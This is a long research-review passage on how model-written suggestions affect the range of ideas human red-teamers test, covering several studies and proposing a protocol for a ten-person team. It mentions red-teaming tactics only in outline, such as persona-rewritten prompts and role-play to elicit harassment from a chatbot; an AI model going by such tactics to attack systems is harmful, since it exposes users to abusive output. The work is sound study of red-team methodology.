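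Yang and colleagues had twenty graduate students test whether ChatGPT could tell which side a text took on feminism and on climate change. The students spent 30 minutes on each subject, one with Weaver and one without, in varied order. They used the last five minutes to choose further concepts worth testing. Students identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver than without it.

Some of those concepts could have been variations on one theme. To check, Yang and colleagues used embeddings to group the students' chosen concepts into 41 clusters for feminism and 46 for climate change. Embeddings should place rising sea levels close to warming seas but far from waste management. Students reached more clusters with Weaver. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already reached, and the gap widened as they went on.

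This is good evidence that model-written suggestions can widen the range of concepts a tester considers, but convenience probably explains part of the gain. Students with Weaver could select concepts from the screen, while those without it had to type every one themselves. Students in the food-waste experiment also had longer lists when they could copy ideas with a button, although they wrote fewer of their own. Choosing a concept also takes less commitment than testing it. In 25 minutes of testing, students found about 11 failures each, with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to help people find more failures in longer sessions, because people without it would run out of concepts, but they did not run longer sessions.

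The students without Weaver still had AI help, because a second tool suggested individual test cases in both conditions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of helping people choose what to test when they already get suggestions for individual test cases.

Suggestions can also affect how people think after they stop using them. At Google, 42 employees who build prototypes with language models listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then each used one of three aids to list the harms of a program that detects toxic text, and then listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Two of the aids were versions of a tool that displayed model-written examples of uses and harms. The third was a written guide with questions and a list of harm categories.

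People who had used one version of the tool listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, and people who had used the other listed 3.00 more. Among people who had used the guide, the average fell by 0.14. Nobody had suggestions to copy from in the final task, and the guide group had just as much practice, so the tool probably taught people something. The harms they listed were rated no more likely or severe on average, but the raters barely agreed with one another.

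The researchers counted the harms participants listed but did not measure how much their lists overlapped. There is some reason to expect overlap, because many participants adopted the tool's way of organising the problem. They started with a use, then considered who it would affect and how it could harm them. If a whole team learned this routine, each member could list more harms while the team approached the system from fewer directions. But most participants already shared a routine before they used any aid, starting from the ways the software might malfunction, so the tool may have replaced one common habit with a more productive one.

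### Reports of new directions

Professional testers also report that suggestions widen their search. Deng and colleagues had automated attackers write in the voices of different characters, then built a version for human testers called PersonaTeaming Playground. The tester describes a character, a model rewrites test prompts to suit that character, and the tester can edit the results or ask for more suggestions. Eleven industry practitioners who evaluate and red-team AI systems tried it.

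All 11 testers were surprised by some of the rewritten prompts and said they would not have thought of those directions, even though they had written the characters. Five also said that some suggestions made them think of situations the suggestions hadn't mentioned. One of them saw a suggestion based on a character's technical skill and thought instead of a character who lacked technical support. This is what cognitive stimulation predicts, since the tester used the suggestion to reach a new idea rather than copying it.

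However, the reports are weak evidence of a wider range. Every practitioner spent about ten minutes without help, then ten with a menu of risk categories and attack styles, and then 30 with the characters. By the last session they had practised, seen examples and become familiar with the task, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects from the effect of the tool. No comparison group worked for the same 50 minutes without help, and people are not very good at judging what they would have thought of on their own. The food-waste students felt inspired by suggestions whether or not their own ideas increased in number or variety.

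The practitioners also each received their own suggestions, based on characters they had written. Ten of the 11 used themselves as one of the characters, often including their hobbies, jobs or home towns. This is closer to giving each tester a different list, which should produce less overlap than a shared list. Nobody compared the practitioners' prompts to find out whether it did.

The characters also affected what people were willing to test. Practitioners were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when writing as themselves, and went further when writing about somebody else. One explained that using "I" felt too close. A tester may think of a hypothesis but not pursue it, so a tool can widen what people test without giving them new ideas.

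### Where the extra failures come from

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports by far the largest experiment. The researchers paid 1,931 crowdworkers to read Wikipedia passages and write questions about them, and randomly assigned each worker to one of 20 arrangements. In 16 of these, workers earned a bonus for every valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. The failures were wrong answers rather than harmful behaviour, but the workers were still searching for inputs that would make a model fail.

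Without help, 1.9% of the workers' questions fooled the model. In the other 15 setups with a bonus, workers could ask a second model for suggestions and then accept, change or ignore them. The ranges in the table cover versions of this second model trained on different sets of questions.

| Which suggestions workers saw first | Suggested questions only | Suggested questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
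| Those the second model considered most probable | 2.3–3.1% | 2.9–5.6% |
| Those the question-answering model was least sure about | 2.4–5.2% | 4.5–7.8% |
| Those the question-answering model answered worst | 4.7–6.3% | 9.5% |

The best arrangements raised the success rate fivefold and cut the working time per success from about 81 minutes to about 11. But in those arrangements, the software had already tested the suggestions on the model and ranked the ones the model answered worst first. Workers could submit a suggestion unchanged, so part of the increase came from workers submitting failures the software had already found.

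A red team's list usually contains untested guesses, so the closest comparison is with workers who saw the most probable questions first and chose the answers themselves. Their success rate was between 1.2 and 1.7 times the unaided rate, a much smaller improvement.

Bartolo and colleagues describe the success rate as an indicator of how diverse the questions were, but they did not measure diversity directly. A success rate can rise as attacks become more alike, as it did for an automated attacker in Tava's experiment.

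Another of their results offers a clue. They trained a new question-answering model on 2,000 questions from each arrangement and tested these models on five sets of questions. On the set that measured how well a model handled unfamiliar kinds of material, the model trained on unaided questions scored 58.8 out of 100, while the 15 models trained on assisted questions from the arrangements with a bonus scored between 54.5 and 58.4. The model trained on unaided questions also scored highest of these 16 on a second set. On the two hardest sets, the best model trained on assisted questions beat it by 3.8 and 6.1 points.

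The suggestions may have made the questions less varied, which would explain the lower scores on unfamiliar material. But the assisted questions may instead have been harder or stranger, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Examining the questions directly would give better evidence than the scores of models trained on them.

Success rates also don't show whether the ideas came from people or the model. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave six practitioners half an hour to find failures with a tool called AdaTest++. Three tested a program that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, and three tested a question-answering bot. The model inside AdaTest++ wrote 80% of the tests that exposed failures in the classifier and 64% of those that exposed failures in the bot.

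Testers could tell the model what kind of sentence they wanted, and several used this to check their own suspicions, so the model did not necessarily come up with most of the hypotheses. One tester suspected that the bot would invent proofs, and asked the model for questions demanding proof of things known to be true and of things known to be false. In a case like this, the model supplies examples for a hypothesis the person already has. A study of narrowing should therefore record where each hypothesis came from, as well as who wrote the final test.

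A tool that makes it easy to produce examples could even reduce the number of kinds of example a person considers. In the PersonaTeaming study, practitioners who edited the rewritten prompts more often had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is more productive than drafting more personas. With 11 people the estimates are very uncertain, and people who were already succeeding may have had more reason to keep editing. But if the pattern is real, testers who want the most successful attacks would do best to work longer on fewer starting points, which could narrow the range of what each person tests.

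### When suggestions set the agenda

In the AdaTest++ study, the three people who tested the text classifier started with a list of 13 topics covering aspects of identity such as age, ability and body type. The three who tested the bot received two examples of failures but no topics.

| Average per person | Text classifier, 13 topics supplied | Question-answering bot, no topics supplied |
|---|---|---|
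| Failures found | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| New topics or sub-topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |

People with the 13 topics skipped open exploration and instead each chose a topic from the list and looked for failures in it. People without topics started from their own lives. One noticed a child's maths textbook nearby and began asking the bot simple maths questions, and another tried questions they would normally type into a search engine. Although a model-written list might well include arithmetic, it would not draw on what each tester happened to have nearby.

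Finding more failures and fewer new topics is consistent with a list narrowing the search, but the list may not have caused the difference. The two groups tested different programs for different faults, and some of the 13 topics already contained example tests. The topics also came from earlier research by people, so any effect would be evidence about lists in general, not about model-written ones.

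Rastogi and colleagues also report that the six practitioners created 27 topics, only two of which overlapped. This is weak evidence that people who use the same tool still think independently, because topics for a text classifier would rarely match topics for a question-answering bot. Only six of the 15 possible pairs of practitioners tested the same program. People also chose how broad to make each topic and what to call it, which could have hidden some similarities.

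The shared topics left some room for variety. One person spent a long time on religion and divided it into smaller and smaller subjects, while the others moved quickly between topics. A list of broad headings may therefore narrow a team less than a list of finished hypotheses, because testers still have to decide what to look for under each heading. In each half of the study, the person who created the most topics relied heavily on the model's suggestions. This suggests that suggestions can widen an individual's range, although evidence from two people is only anecdotal.

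People with less experience may accept whatever a model gives them. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, asked 41 master's students to judge 20 security threats to two software systems. Half of the threats were real and half false. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group could ask ChatGPT about each threat, one had a diagram of how data moves through the system, one had both, and one had neither.

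| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with ChatGPT accepted more threats, both real and false. Without a diagram, the extra real threats and the extra false ones nearly cancelled out. Students with both ChatGPT and a diagram did little better than random guessing, which would average ten right. The groups had only about ten students each, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

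All 21 students who could ask ChatGPT took its first answer. Ten of them were new to security, nine had attended some lectures on it, and only two had practical experience. A red team that accepted a false threat would usually just run a failed test, but taking the first answer could matter more. If testers treat a list the same way and start at the top, they could spend most of their time on the first few items, however varied the rest are.

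The students judged threats that someone else had written, so the experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have limited the threats they thought of. Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat it with practitioners, but they don't appear to have published any results. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment with 98 participants, but that experiment is about the diagrams.

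People also commonly use AI to judge ideas in red-teaming itself. In *Red Teaming* (2026), d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues analyse an exercise from the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE. Participants received a threat scenario, then used an AI tool to evaluate and revise an idea for acting against a hostile group. Their messages to the tool fell into three broad types: gathering information, generating ideas and evaluating ideas. Participants did not test an AI system, and the published summary mentions no comparison group.

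Testers may still converge on similar ideas even if they never see a model-written list. Suppose five testers each think of ten hypotheses without help, then ask the same model which ones are worth pursuing. If the model tends to recommend hypotheses about familiar kinds of failure, the five may end up testing similar things even though their original ideas were quite different.

### What the suggestions leave out

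How much a team loses by relying on suggestions depends partly on how many of its own ideas the suggestions already contain. Two studies give very different figures.

Yang and colleagues checked whether Weaver's maps contained the concepts that students had identified without Weaver. The maps contained 87% of the 145 concepts for feminism and 91% of the 185 for climate change. Most of the missing concepts either were very specific or combined two ideas, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. The maps usually contained both ideas separately, but a person had to combine them.

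*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 proposed software changes. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements as the human reviewers did, but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised.

The gap between roughly 90% and 10% has several likely causes. Weaver's maps held far more concepts than a tester would read, so a tester might never see a concept that a map contained. The students whose concepts served as the standard had also seen model-written test cases, which may have made their concepts more like the model's. Most importantly, a broad subject is easier to anticipate than a specific fault in a piece of code. Likewise, a red-team list could include "privacy" and still miss the privacy failure that an experienced tester would spot. Newer models would probably find more of the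 reviewers' issues than ChatGPT-4 did, but a list's length would still be a poor guide to what it covers.

One practitioner in the PersonaTeaming study noticed that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it, but still considered them a useful starting point. A team that relied on such prompts could test whether a system insults a group without testing the requests that people in that group would make.

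### From one tester to a team

These studies provide evidence that suggestions about what to test can help one person consider more kinds of failure, and that suggestions can help people find more failures per hour, especially when software has already tried them on the system. Neither result establishes that a team as a whole covers a wider range of failures.

Pooled range is the average individual range, $\bar R$, multiplied by $m$, the equivalent number of testers with no ideas in common. Suppose a shared list raised every tester's individual range by 57.6%, the same percentage by which Weaver increased the number of concepts. The pooled range would still fall if $m$ fell by more than 37%, because 1/1.576 is about 0.63. In the invented team of five, $m$ fell by about 61%.

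In an experiment with real people, the fall in $m$ outweighed the rise in $\bar R$. Using Google in Oppenheimer and Patterson's umbrella task raised $\bar R$ by 24% but lowered the pooled range of groups of nine or more, so $m$ must have been more than 19% lower in those groups. It is unknown whether Weaver or a model-written list would lower $m$ enough to outweigh the rise in $\bar R$.

Researchers may be able to get a first answer from existing data. If the four groups in Yang and colleagues' design were the same size, ten students tested each subject with Weaver and ten tested it without. Researchers could count the clusters that each set of ten reached between them and compare the totals. They could compare the harms that Google's employees listed in the same way, with 14 people for each aid. Bartolo and colleagues' collections would allow a much larger comparison, because workers in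 every arrangement received passages from the same source. Researchers would have to sort the questions into kinds and compare equal numbers of workers.

These reanalyses would still leave out the central feature of the problem, one fixed list that everybody reads. A direct test would need many participants, because a real team of five gives only one measurement of pooled range. Ten teams with a list and ten without would require 100 testers, and Deng and colleagues found it extremely difficult to recruit 11 people with professional experience.

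If the testers work separately, though, a researcher can form many nominal groups from the same people, as Oppenheimer and Patterson did. This would require far fewer participants, but the groups would share members, so they wouldn't be independent measurements. The result would apply best to exercises in which people work alone. Feffer and colleagues reviewed exercises that include both individual and team-based testing, and testers who talk to one another could spread a listed idea further or argue each other out of it.

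## Ways to keep human ideas independent

Instead of giving everyone the same model-written list at the start, a team leader can decide when testers see the model's ideas, who sees which ones, and whether testers should copy them, answer questions about them or avoid them. Researchers have tried most of these arrangements on people writing stories or inventing products. They have tested only one, paying for novelty, on people recruited to attack a language model, and those people had no list.

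### Writing before reading

The simplest safeguard is for testers to write down their own hypotheses before anyone opens the list, because reading it can make them forget ideas. If each member of the invented team of five logs three ideas of their own first, the team can still test those ideas even if members later forget them.

Having testers write their own ideas before reading the AI's works only if the team keeps what they wrote first. In the plastic-pollution experiment by Fan and colleagues, everyone wrote for two rounds of five to seven minutes, and two of the five groups saw the model's suggestions only at the start of the second round. The instructions then invited people to refine, expand or replace their first ideas. Those two groups' texts moved towards the suggestions, so some of their own ideas were probably lost from the final versions. A red team can avoid this by having testers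 add new lines after reading and leave the old ones unchanged.

One argument for reading the suggestions early is that both groups that saw them from the start got higher creativity ratings than the groups that saw them late, which in turn did better than the group with no suggestions. The early groups also had the suggestions for twice as long, which may explain part of their lead. But the judges rated one final answer per person, and a red team needs many different hypotheses more than it needs each tester's best one.

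Labelling the list as AI-written doesn't seem to help people resist it. Fan and colleagues put some suggestions under the heading "AI-generated ideas" and others under "Ideas from others". People's ideas were closer to the suggestions labelled as AI-generated (an average embedding distance of 0.61, compared with 0.73). That heading was also bold and had an icon, so it may have drawn more attention. Hiding the source isn't a good alternative, since 64% of the people who saw unlabelled suggestions guessed that they came from an AI.

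Teams can also alternate between writing and reading. In La Scala and colleagues' classroom experiment, some groups saw each other's ideas immediately, while others worked in rounds and saw them only after each round. Working in rounds strengthened collaboration, but each student produced fewer ideas, and the groups ran over their 15 minutes. Each of the four arrangements had its own classroom and facilitator, so differences between the rooms could explain some of this. La Scala and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who alternated between solitary and group work produced more high-quality ideas.

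Another reason to put the unaided session first is that the effects of reading AI suggestions may last. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes an experiment by Kumar and others in which reading ready-made lists of model-written ideas or strategies could improve people's performance at the time but make their later, unaided work worse. The Google employees who listed more harms after using a model-written aid are evidence in the other direction, so the lasting effect may depend on whether people learn a method from the suggestions or just read answers.

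Writing down ideas before seeing the AI list takes time, and a short session may not be enough. A tester who stops after five minutes may have written down only the ideas that everyone else had too. Testers who know a list is coming may also make less effort. Nobody has established how long red-teamers need. A leader could let the session run until most testers have gone several minutes without adding a new kind of hypothesis.

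### Giving the list to half the team

A leader often can't tell in advance whether a list will widen or narrow a team's range. Giving the list to only some of the testers limits the damage if it narrows that range. The table shows by how much in the earlier model, where ten testers each have time to consider ten of 100 possible hypotheses. Testers who get the list behave as they did in the earlier examples, and the others behave as if there were no list.

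| Testers' habits and the list | Nobody has the list | Five testers have it | All ten have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random; list of 20 random hypotheses | 65 | 60 | 45 |
| Favour the obvious; list of 20 non-obvious hypotheses | 45 | 52 | 53 |
| Favour the obvious; list of the 20 obvious hypotheses | 45 | 38 | 29 |

Five readers provide nearly all the benefit of a good list, because together they already cover most of its items. If the list is poor, the team loses seven hypotheses instead of 16. Giving the list to half the team is therefore a sensible default for a leader who hasn't been able to judge its quality.

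These are calculations, and nobody has tried the arrangement on a real team. It would fail quickly if testers shared a chat channel, since one pasted item could reach everyone. The arrangement also leaves half the team without reminders of known failures, so someone has to check at the end that the team tested the important items. In return, the testers without the list show what the others might have thought of without it, which a leader can't find out if everybody reads the list.

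### Different ideas for different people

If everyone needs some help, the leader can give each tester different suggestions. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, used short stories to test whether the convergence Doshi and Hauser had found came from using AI at all or from giving everyone similar AI ideas.

In one study, a model invented ten characters that combined traits such as cultural background, thinking style and profession. A model then wrote 30 usable plots for each character about an adventure on another planet. Plots for the same character had an average embedding similarity of 87.4, on a scale where identical texts score 100, and plots for different characters had an average of 82.9. Thirty plots from Doshi and Hauser's plain request scored 91.0.

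The characters may not explain all of that difference. The model wrote each character's plots as one long list, so it could avoid repeating earlier ones. The plain request ran 30 separate times, on an older model. A red-team leader might get part of the gain just by asking for a long list.

Next, Wan and Kalman analysed stories by 97 people. Some worked alone, and others could request either one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the 300. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, one plot had raised the similarity of people's stories by 0.87 points and five plots by 0.72. With the varied plots, similarity fell by 0.49 points with one plot and 0.36 with up to five, though both changes could be due to chance.

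The experiment was large enough for this result to be informative. The published figures imply a 95% range of about −1.4 to +0.4 for one plot and −1.3 to +0.6 for five, and the increases Doshi and Hauser found lie outside those ranges. So the varied plots probably prevented convergence on the scale seen before. The further suggestion that a single varied plot makes stories more diverse than no plot has much less support. One analysis found a significant gain (p = 0.019), but a more cautious one that gave each story a single score did not (p = 0.103).

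The experiment had no group that received plots from the plain request, so the comparison depends on an earlier study with different participants. It also tested varied ideas and separate distribution together. If all 33 people in the one-plot group requested a plot, only about two of the 528 possible pairs of writers would have received the same one. If a leader instead used ten characters to write one list and gave it to the whole team, everyone would see the same ideas.

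Some characters are also more useful than others. The plots for the most distinctive one, a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, were 7.7 points more similar to each other than to the other characters' plots. For a North American character interested in business, the gap was only 2.5 points. Wan and Kalman suggest that the second character resembled what is already common in the model's training data. A "typical user" of a maths tutor might likewise add little to a red team's lists.

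Separate lists for each tester are easy to write, but one tester may get a much weaker list than another, and two failures that only make sense together may end up on different people's lists. A leader can make the lists more even by checking that each contains a few plausible items from different parts of the system.

### Asking questions instead of giving answers

A model can also help without generating hypotheses. In the first of two experiments by Maier and colleagues, 486 people thought of new uses for car parts such as cameras, lights and seats. One group had no AI. In three other groups, people wrote an initial idea, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote it, suggested changes to it, or provided hints and questions about it, depending on the group. The last group could use an ordinary chatbot however they liked.

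The variety score in the table is the average distance between each final idea's embedding and the mean embedding of the other ideas in its group. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated quality from 1 to 7, and participants rated their own mental effort from 0 to 100.

| What the model did | Variety | Quality | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |
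| Rewrote the person's idea | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Offered suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| Gave hints and asked questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| Acted as an ordinary chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |

The planned tests of variety compared only the groups with AI and showed that questions led to more varied ideas than rewriting did. The published averages and spreads suggest that, compared with no AI, questions increased variety and rewriting reduced it, both by more than chance would usually produce. The difference between suggestions and no AI is small enough to be due to chance.

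Writing first does not always keep ideas independent. People in the rewriting group wrote their own ideas before involving the model, but the pool still narrowed, apparently because they let the model replace what they had written. The researchers examined 20 conversations from each group, and 90% of those in the rewriting group ended with the person accepting the model's version without developing it further. In the metaphor experiment, the model refined only the explanations, and the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI. A red-teamer who asks a chatbot to "improve" a hypothesis should therefore keep the original.

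The group that answered questions did more of the thinking. One person began with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. After learning from the model that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a security system that detects threats. The model's output included facts and comparisons with other fields as well as questions, so the experiment can't show whether questions alone would have worked.

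The advantage of questions looks less dependable after the second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for university students. Questions again led to more varied ideas than one-step rewriting, but the effect was about half as large. People with an ordinary chatbot had more varied ideas than those who answered questions, and this time people given suggestions had ideas at least as varied as those with the ordinary chatbot. Maier and colleagues think product ideas may have required people to start from a real need, which left them freer to use suggestions as inspiration. Because one-step rewriting led to less varied ideas than questions in both experiments, a team should not let a model rewrite everyone's ideas in one step.

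For a red team, the questions could build on what each tester has already written. If a tester guesses that the maths tutor will accept a wrong answer from a confident pupil, the model might ask who else uses the tutor, or how a mistake could go unnoticed. Answering questions takes more effort than reading a list. The questions could also steer testers if they contain answers or if everyone gets the same ones, since ten testers asked "What about privacy?" will probably all think about privacy.

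### Showing people which ideas are common

Testers need to know which ideas are common before they can avoid them. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a writing tool that shows people a model's usual answers. The tool runs a request 12 times, places the answers on a map according to their embeddings, and colours the crowded area yellow. The user can then move a slider to make the model write something further from that area.

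The tool compares the word choices of a larger and a smaller model and lowers the chance of words that both favour. It also penalises phrases that keep recurring and blocks very unlikely words to keep the text readable. It needs direct access to the models' word probabilities, so the researchers used two small models with downloadable weights.

In tests on 30 requests, the strong setting moved the text 85 to 167% further from the average of the model's usual answers. The abstract calls this a gain in "semantic diversity", but the measure doesn't show how much the answers differed from one another, since they can all move away from the usual ones and still end up fairly close together. For creative requests, the average distance between answers rose from 0.40 to 0.49, or about 23%.

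Sixteen people then rated finished texts and found those from the strong setting more coherent and more useful (3.60 versus 3.10 out of 5) than the model's ordinary output. None of the raters wrote anything with the tool, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the map makes people's own ideas more varied.

Before the researchers explained the yellow area, only four of the 16 people understood that it marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. If red-teamers made that mistake, the display would lead them toward the popular hypotheses it was meant to help them avoid. Khan and Wester recommend explicitly labelling the area "common".

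A red-team leader could skip the map and show testers a short page of headings titled "Many people will already think of these". Such warnings have had mixed results in experiments on fixation, so the page could cause some of the fixation it is meant to prevent. Headings should be safer than complete hypotheses because they contain fewer details to copy.

### Using the list as a record

Testers can also use a list to see which work someone else is already doing. The leader divides the items among the testers, or has software test them, and asks everyone to spend the rest of their time on hypotheses that aren't listed.

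In the model with 100 hypotheses, suppose the ten testers divide the list of 20 between them, two items each, and spend their other eight choices at random on the 80 unlisted hypotheses. The team then covers all 20 listed hypotheses and about 52 others, or 72 in total. If software tests the list and each person spends all ten choices on unlisted hypotheses, the total rises to about 79, compared with 65 without a list and 45 when everyone chooses freely from it. The same list can therefore help the team if testers treat its items as work already assigned, or harm it if they treat them as suggestions.

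The calculation optimistically assumes that testers can think of unlisted hypotheses as easily as listed ones. Nobody has tested the arrangement with red-teamers. The closest evidence comes from the software inspection experiments, in which separate assignments with detailed procedures worked better than a shared checklist. If each item has only one owner, a weak tester may miss a failure that a colleague would have found, so important items should have two.

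Telling testers to look "somewhere else" also gives them little direction. In their draft paper, Rehse and colleagues point out that a novelty score shows whether a tester's latest result was new, but not which areas remain unexplored. They suggest that testers may need explicit guidance towards those areas. They also found that people paid for novelty wrote messages in a different region of the embedding space from people paid only for harm. They suggest this may be because people share beliefs about what counts as novel. If so, testers who all try to be unusual could still come up with similar ideas.

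A grid gives more precise directions. The rows might be types of user and the columns types of harm, and the leader assigns different testers to different empty cells. Quaye and colleagues found four empty cells among people's image-generator prompts. But a grid can only show missing combinations of the categories it already has. Some testers should work without it, or the team will miss any failure that needs a new row or column.

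### Paying for new kinds of failure

Payment is the only one of these measures that researchers have tested on people attacking a language model. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026) gives the fuller account of the two experiments by Rehse, Valet and Walter. The researchers preregistered both, publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They recruited 521 people for the first and 554 for the second, and asked them to make a small chatbot produce harassing text in three separate conversations.

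Software scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. It also scored novelty, using the distance to the nearest reply that anyone in the same group had already obtained in another conversation. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus based on it. The other group saw both scores, and their bonus depended on the two multiplied together. With a harassment score of $h$ and a novelty score of $v$ between 0 and 1, the bonuses for one conversation were proportional to

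$$h \;\text{(control)}, \qquad h \times v \;\text{(first experiment)}, \qquad h \times (1 + v) \;\text{(second experiment)}.$$

The second experiment changed the payment formula to address a fairness problem. Under the first formula, people paid for novelty could never earn more than the control group for the same harassment score, so they might have made less effort. The new formula ensured that they never earned less than the control group for the same score.

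The main outcome was novelty-weighted harassment, $h \times v$, averaged over the best reply from each conversation. The researchers expected paying for novelty to raise this average, but it fell both times.

| Average score | First experiment, control | First experiment, paid for novelty | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, paid for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
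| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Walter describes the falls in novelty-weighted harassment as statistically significant, but the two-sided p-values are 0.050 and 0.074, so each result is borderline by itself. The fall in harassment alone is much clearer, at 28% in the first experiment and 22% in the second. Novelty hardly changed, so people paid for both goals did worse on harassment without doing measurably better on novelty.

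Lower pay doesn't explain this, because the result was similar when the novelty group could earn more. Rehse and colleagues also reported no significant difference in how many messages the groups sent. But the second formula also gave people a much weaker reason to seek novelty. If a tester keeps harassment constant and raises novelty from 0.3 to 0.4, the bonus increases by a third under the first formula and by only 8% under the second. The second experiment therefore can't show what generous pay combined with a strong novelty incentive would do.

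The payments made people's messages more diverse, but not the chatbot's replies as a whole. When the researchers counted only replies above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's replies were more novel at most of the levels they tried. This looks encouraging for a red team, which has little use for novel but harmless replies. However, the filter removes different replies from each group, so random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison. The people who could still succeed under the harder rules may have been more inventive to begin with.

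Skill mattered more than the bonus. The better half of the participants produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harassment in both groups. Many participants relied on their own hostile language, which worked less well than indirect approaches such as role-play. Walter recommends selecting and training testers and setting a minimum standard of harm before adding any reward for novelty.

One untested way to follow that advice is to pay a fixed bonus for every confirmed failure above the minimum, and a further bonus if it is the first of its kind. Testers could then concentrate on making an attack work, because small similarities to earlier attacks wouldn't reduce its value. But people would have to decide what counts as a new kind, and testers might delay reporting a failure or split one failure into several. The participants in these experiments had no list, so nobody knows whether paying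 for novelty would stop red-teamers from copying one.

### A protocol for ten testers

The following plan is for ten people testing the maths tutor over a six-hour day. It combines the better-supported arrangements and keeps half the team away from the list for most of the day. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tried that step on the task named, though nobody has tested the whole sequence.

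| Step | What the team does | Tested or untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | The leader has a model write several lists for different characters, removes duplicates, selects 20 varied hypotheses and keeps them hidden | Characters tested on story plots; selection untested |
| 2. Write alone, 45 minutes | Each tester writes one-sentence hypotheses without AI or conversation, and the leader locks the log | Working alone tested on brainstorming; length untested |
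| 3. Answer questions, 15 minutes | A chatbot asks each tester about their own hypotheses, and the tester adds new ones without changing the old | Tested on inventions with hints included, mixed results; questions alone untested |
| 4. Draw lots | Five testers get four different items each from the list, and the other five get none | Untested |
| 5. Test separately, two hours | Testers try their own hypotheses and any items they received, and log new ideas as they have them | Working separately tested on brainstorming and programming |
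| 6. Share results, 20 minutes | Everyone reports what worked and what failed | Occasional sharing tested on route planning |
| 7. Fill gaps, 90 minutes | The leader sends six testers to different empty cells of a grid, and four choose for themselves | Untested |
| 8. Open the list, 20 minutes | Everyone reads all 20 items, checks for important ones that nobody has tried, and adds any last hypotheses | Late reading tested on plastic-pollution ideas; checking untested |

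Testers earn a fixed fee for the day. If the organisers want to add bonuses, they should require findings to meet a minimum standard of harm, because scoring them by harm multiplied by novelty has already failed twice.

Step 4 slightly reduces coverage so that the leader can compare testers who read list items with testers who didn't, and find out whether reading the items changed what people thought of. In the model with 100 hypotheses, if five testers each get four items and otherwise avoid the list, and the other five get none, the ten together would cover about 68 hypotheses. Dividing the list among all ten would cover 72.

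To make that possible, the log needs an entry for every hypothesis, including those that nobody has time to test:

- the hypothesis in one sentence, with the tester's name and the time
- whether it came from the tester alone, a question, a list item, a colleague or a chatbot
- which list items the tester had read by then
- whether anyone tested it, and what happened
- the kind of failure it exposed, if any

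After the exercise, two people who don't know which participants had list items sort the hypotheses into kinds. The leader sets the assigned items aside and compares the new hypotheses that the two groups of five logged during step 5, before anyone shared results. The hypotheses from step 2 show whether the groups already differed.

Suppose both groups covered about 25 kinds in step 2. In step 5, testers in both groups add an average of four new kinds each, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But the five testers without list items add 15 different kinds between them, while the five with items add only nine. Dividing these totals by the average gives 3.75 and 2.25, so the new ideas of the testers with list items overlap much more.

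Chance could produce that gap, since one group may contain more people who think alike. There are 252 ways to divide ten testers into a group of five with items and a group of five without. The leader can calculate the gap in new kinds for every division and see where the real one ranks. If no more than 12 of the 252 divisions, including the real one, give a gap at least as large in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. A test with ten people can detect only a large effect, so the team should keep the same log format and combine the results of several exercises.

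The leader should also count confirmed failures that were on the list separately from those that weren't. If the testers with items find more listed failures than the others but fewer unlisted ones, the leader should keep the list closed until step 8 in the next exercise. If they find at least as many unlisted failures as the others, and their new ideas overlap no more than the others' do, the leader can give items to more of the team.
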